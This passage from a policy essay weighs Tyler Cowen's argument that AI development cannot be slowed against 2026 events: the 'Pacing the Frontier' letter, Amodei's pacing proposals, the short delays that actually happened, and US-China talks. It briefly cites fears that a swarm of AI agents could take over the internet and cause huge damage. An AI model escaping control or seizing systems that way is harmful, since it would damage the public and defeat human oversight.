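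People can also prepare to halt AI development without halting it now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decide to. Carlsmith calls something similar "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that people who reject all restraint, but admit that humanity might need it to survive, are in effect planning to die in those cases. Cowen could reply that such brakes would give governments dangerous powers even if they never used them on AI. That is a reason to limit the powers carefully, but it doesn't show that the brakes can't be built.

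### The calls to slow down in 2026

The people asking for a pause in 2023 were mostly outside the leading companies, but in 2026 the companies' own staff and chief executives began to ask for something similar. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures by early August, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. As Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given country or group of countries build AI above a specified level of ability. Earlier in July,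 the same group had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The letter attributes the lack of restraint mainly to competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as one in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. The table gives invented values for one company, where higher is better.

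| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| This company races | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a company one point more than slowing down, whatever its rival does, so both companies race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. If a regulator imposes a 2-point penalty on any company that races, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Companies may therefore be able to stop together even though none will stop alone.

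A penalty may be unnecessary if the companies fear their own systems. Suppose that racing against a rival that slows down is worth only 2.5 to a company, because it thinks it might lose control of what it builds. The company then prefers to slow down as long as it can trust the rival to do the same, and independent inspection could provide that trust. Whether a race is inevitable therefore depends partly on how dangerous people believe AI to be. Mowshowitz made a related criticism of Cowen, arguing that treating the race as settled would make it faster and less safe.

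In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one at OpenAI might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (reproduced in *Pacing consensus*, Sloan, 2026). A letter published that month by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the laboratories to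 negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with measures including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. He also argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and so rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

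Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Critics who want stronger rules have a similar suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted after the September essay that Amodei's worries had not led Anthropic to delay selling its shares to the public. He argued that outside monitors have little effect unless a government can punish those who ignore them, as it can with banks. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the call might be sincere but that a slower pace would also help the leading laboratories strategically. These suspicions are a reason to examine the details of the rules, but a company can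 profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

### What actually slowed anything

Most of these events were statements, and a chief executive can support a slowdown without delaying their own company's work. A few events did cause delays. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes two that affected releases. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports a delay at Anthropic. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) adds that a 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period was already in force there.

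| Event in 2026 | Effect on development or release |
|---|---|
| Federal export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic suspended both models for weeks |
| Rollout of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI held it back |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI paused its own training |
| Anthropic's internal waiting period | 14 days |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None directly |
| Support for Amodei's call in September | None directly |
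| Amodei's proposals for a law | None so far |

The delays were short, and some affected only the release of finished models. If a company trains a new generation every six months and does nothing useful while it waits, a 14-day delay would lengthen the cycle by about 8%, and a 90-day delay by about half.

Still, the suspension of Fable 5 counts against the strongest version of Cowen's premise. He wrote in 2023 that the federal consumer product safety agency was not going to ban these models, and it did not. But three years later another part of the government used national security powers to take a leading model off the market. Cowen had partly anticipated this. In April 2023 he wrote on Marginal Revolution that talk of doom would give more influence to national security officials, because they "own" the subject of existential risk in American politics. He was warning that people worried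 about AI would end up speeding it up, but in this case the officials slowed it down, at least for a few weeks.

His remark that there was little panic in Washington went out of date almost as fast. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By June 2026 Trump had issued his own AI order, and Amodei wanted it to go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Congress has moved more slowly. Many senior Democrats said privately in the summer that they saw no advantage in proposing a bill on frontier AI before the next Congress, according to *AI Tech Brief*. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they are divided between those who want to freeze data centre construction and those who worry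 about China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation on AI, since governments could not revive the World Trade Organization, make the United Nations work or stop the war in Ukraine. But rival powers have sometimes agreed to limit a specific danger despite disagreeing on most other things. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

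Governments have taken a few such steps on AI. In November 2023 China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps limited what anyone could build. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson still saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI, and wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the only constraints on the AI race were financial and physical.

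After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

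Cowen was therefore wrong that no cooperation was under discussion, but so far he has been right that none of it would restrain development. An incident channel may help in a crisis, and it requires neither country to give anything up. A limit on training would be much harder, because each country would have to check the other's data centres. Some analysts would oppose such a limit even if the two governments could enforce it. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) point out that countries are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power.

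### What Cowen said in 2026

In 2026 Cowen relied much more on inevitability and competition than on uncertainty. When a friend asked that summer what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered, "Not much." He expected AI to keep advancing even if the market crashed and some of the major companies went bankrupt, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. But he said the exact speed would vary with economic and political circumstances. This is weaker than his 2023 claim that society had already taken the plunge, since political circumstances include laws.

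In his Free Press column of 15 March, *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, he argued that the government might be tempted to slow AI but America's enemies would not. He also opposed nationalising AI, on the grounds that private companies had built the strongest models and governments had a poor record with advanced software.

He has also become willing to forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that he told an audience in New York in May that "AI will not bring mass unemployment," though he expected it to change most jobs. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) gives his estimate that human bottlenecks will limit AI's boost to annual growth to about half a percentage point, from roughly 2% to 2.5%. These are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, which he had said nobody could make well. The growth figure also weakens his case for hurry.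 Delaying the extra growth by six months would leave the economy only about 0.25% smaller than it would be without the delay.

In an interview with The Point that The Book Haven quotes, Tyler Cowen said he had "never been convinced" that AI would rise up and destroy the world. He expressed milder concerns in a post that New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on Robert Wright's The God Test* (2026) reproduces. He was "somewhat worried" about how people's sense of awe would change, and wondered whether society was still good at steering grand visions.

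In August, Cowen offered a new reason for doubting people who worry about AI risk. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he asked why they do not spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if the stock market falls sharply. The journalist Tom Chivers had said that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone, so a bet against the market would probably lose, and would be useless if everyone died. Cowen replied that most of the bad scenarios include a frightening period beforehand, when the options would pay out. He suggested that the worriers may not buy them because deep down they sense that "it really won't be that bad after all".

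This is close to the conclusion that Alexander attributed to Cowen in 2023, though Cowen now draws it from people's investments instead of from ignorance. The inference is weak. An option that costs $1 and pays $20 in a crash that people live through is worth buying, on average, only if the chance of such a crash is above 5%. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 20% and the chance of an earlier, survivable crash at 2%, and sensibly not buy the option. People often buy insurance at worse than fair odds, so Cowen's challenge has some force against anyone who expects a long and visible decline. But Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, observed that people worried about safety mostly give optimistic investment advice because, like the optimists, they expect AI to become extremely powerful.

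### Inevitability without radical uncertainty

If slowing AI development could not change the chance of survival, the case for a halt would be weak whether the risk was 90% or 1%. Cowen's practical argument therefore does not depend on radical uncertainty, and somebody who is sure that AI is very dangerous could accept it. That person would still have good reason to fund alignment research and testing, which do not require stopping anyone from developing AI.

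The probabilities matter again if a slowdown can make some difference. Suppose a short delay lowers the value of a good future by 1%. At a 33% risk of extinction, the delay is worthwhile on average if it lowers that risk by about 0.7 percentage points. At a 5% risk, it has to lower the risk by about one point, and at a 1% risk, it has to eliminate the risk altogether. The events of 2026 suggest that governments and companies can delay AI by weeks, and perhaps longer if they try. Anyone who accepts this needs at least a rough estimate of the risk to decide whether a delay is worthwhile.
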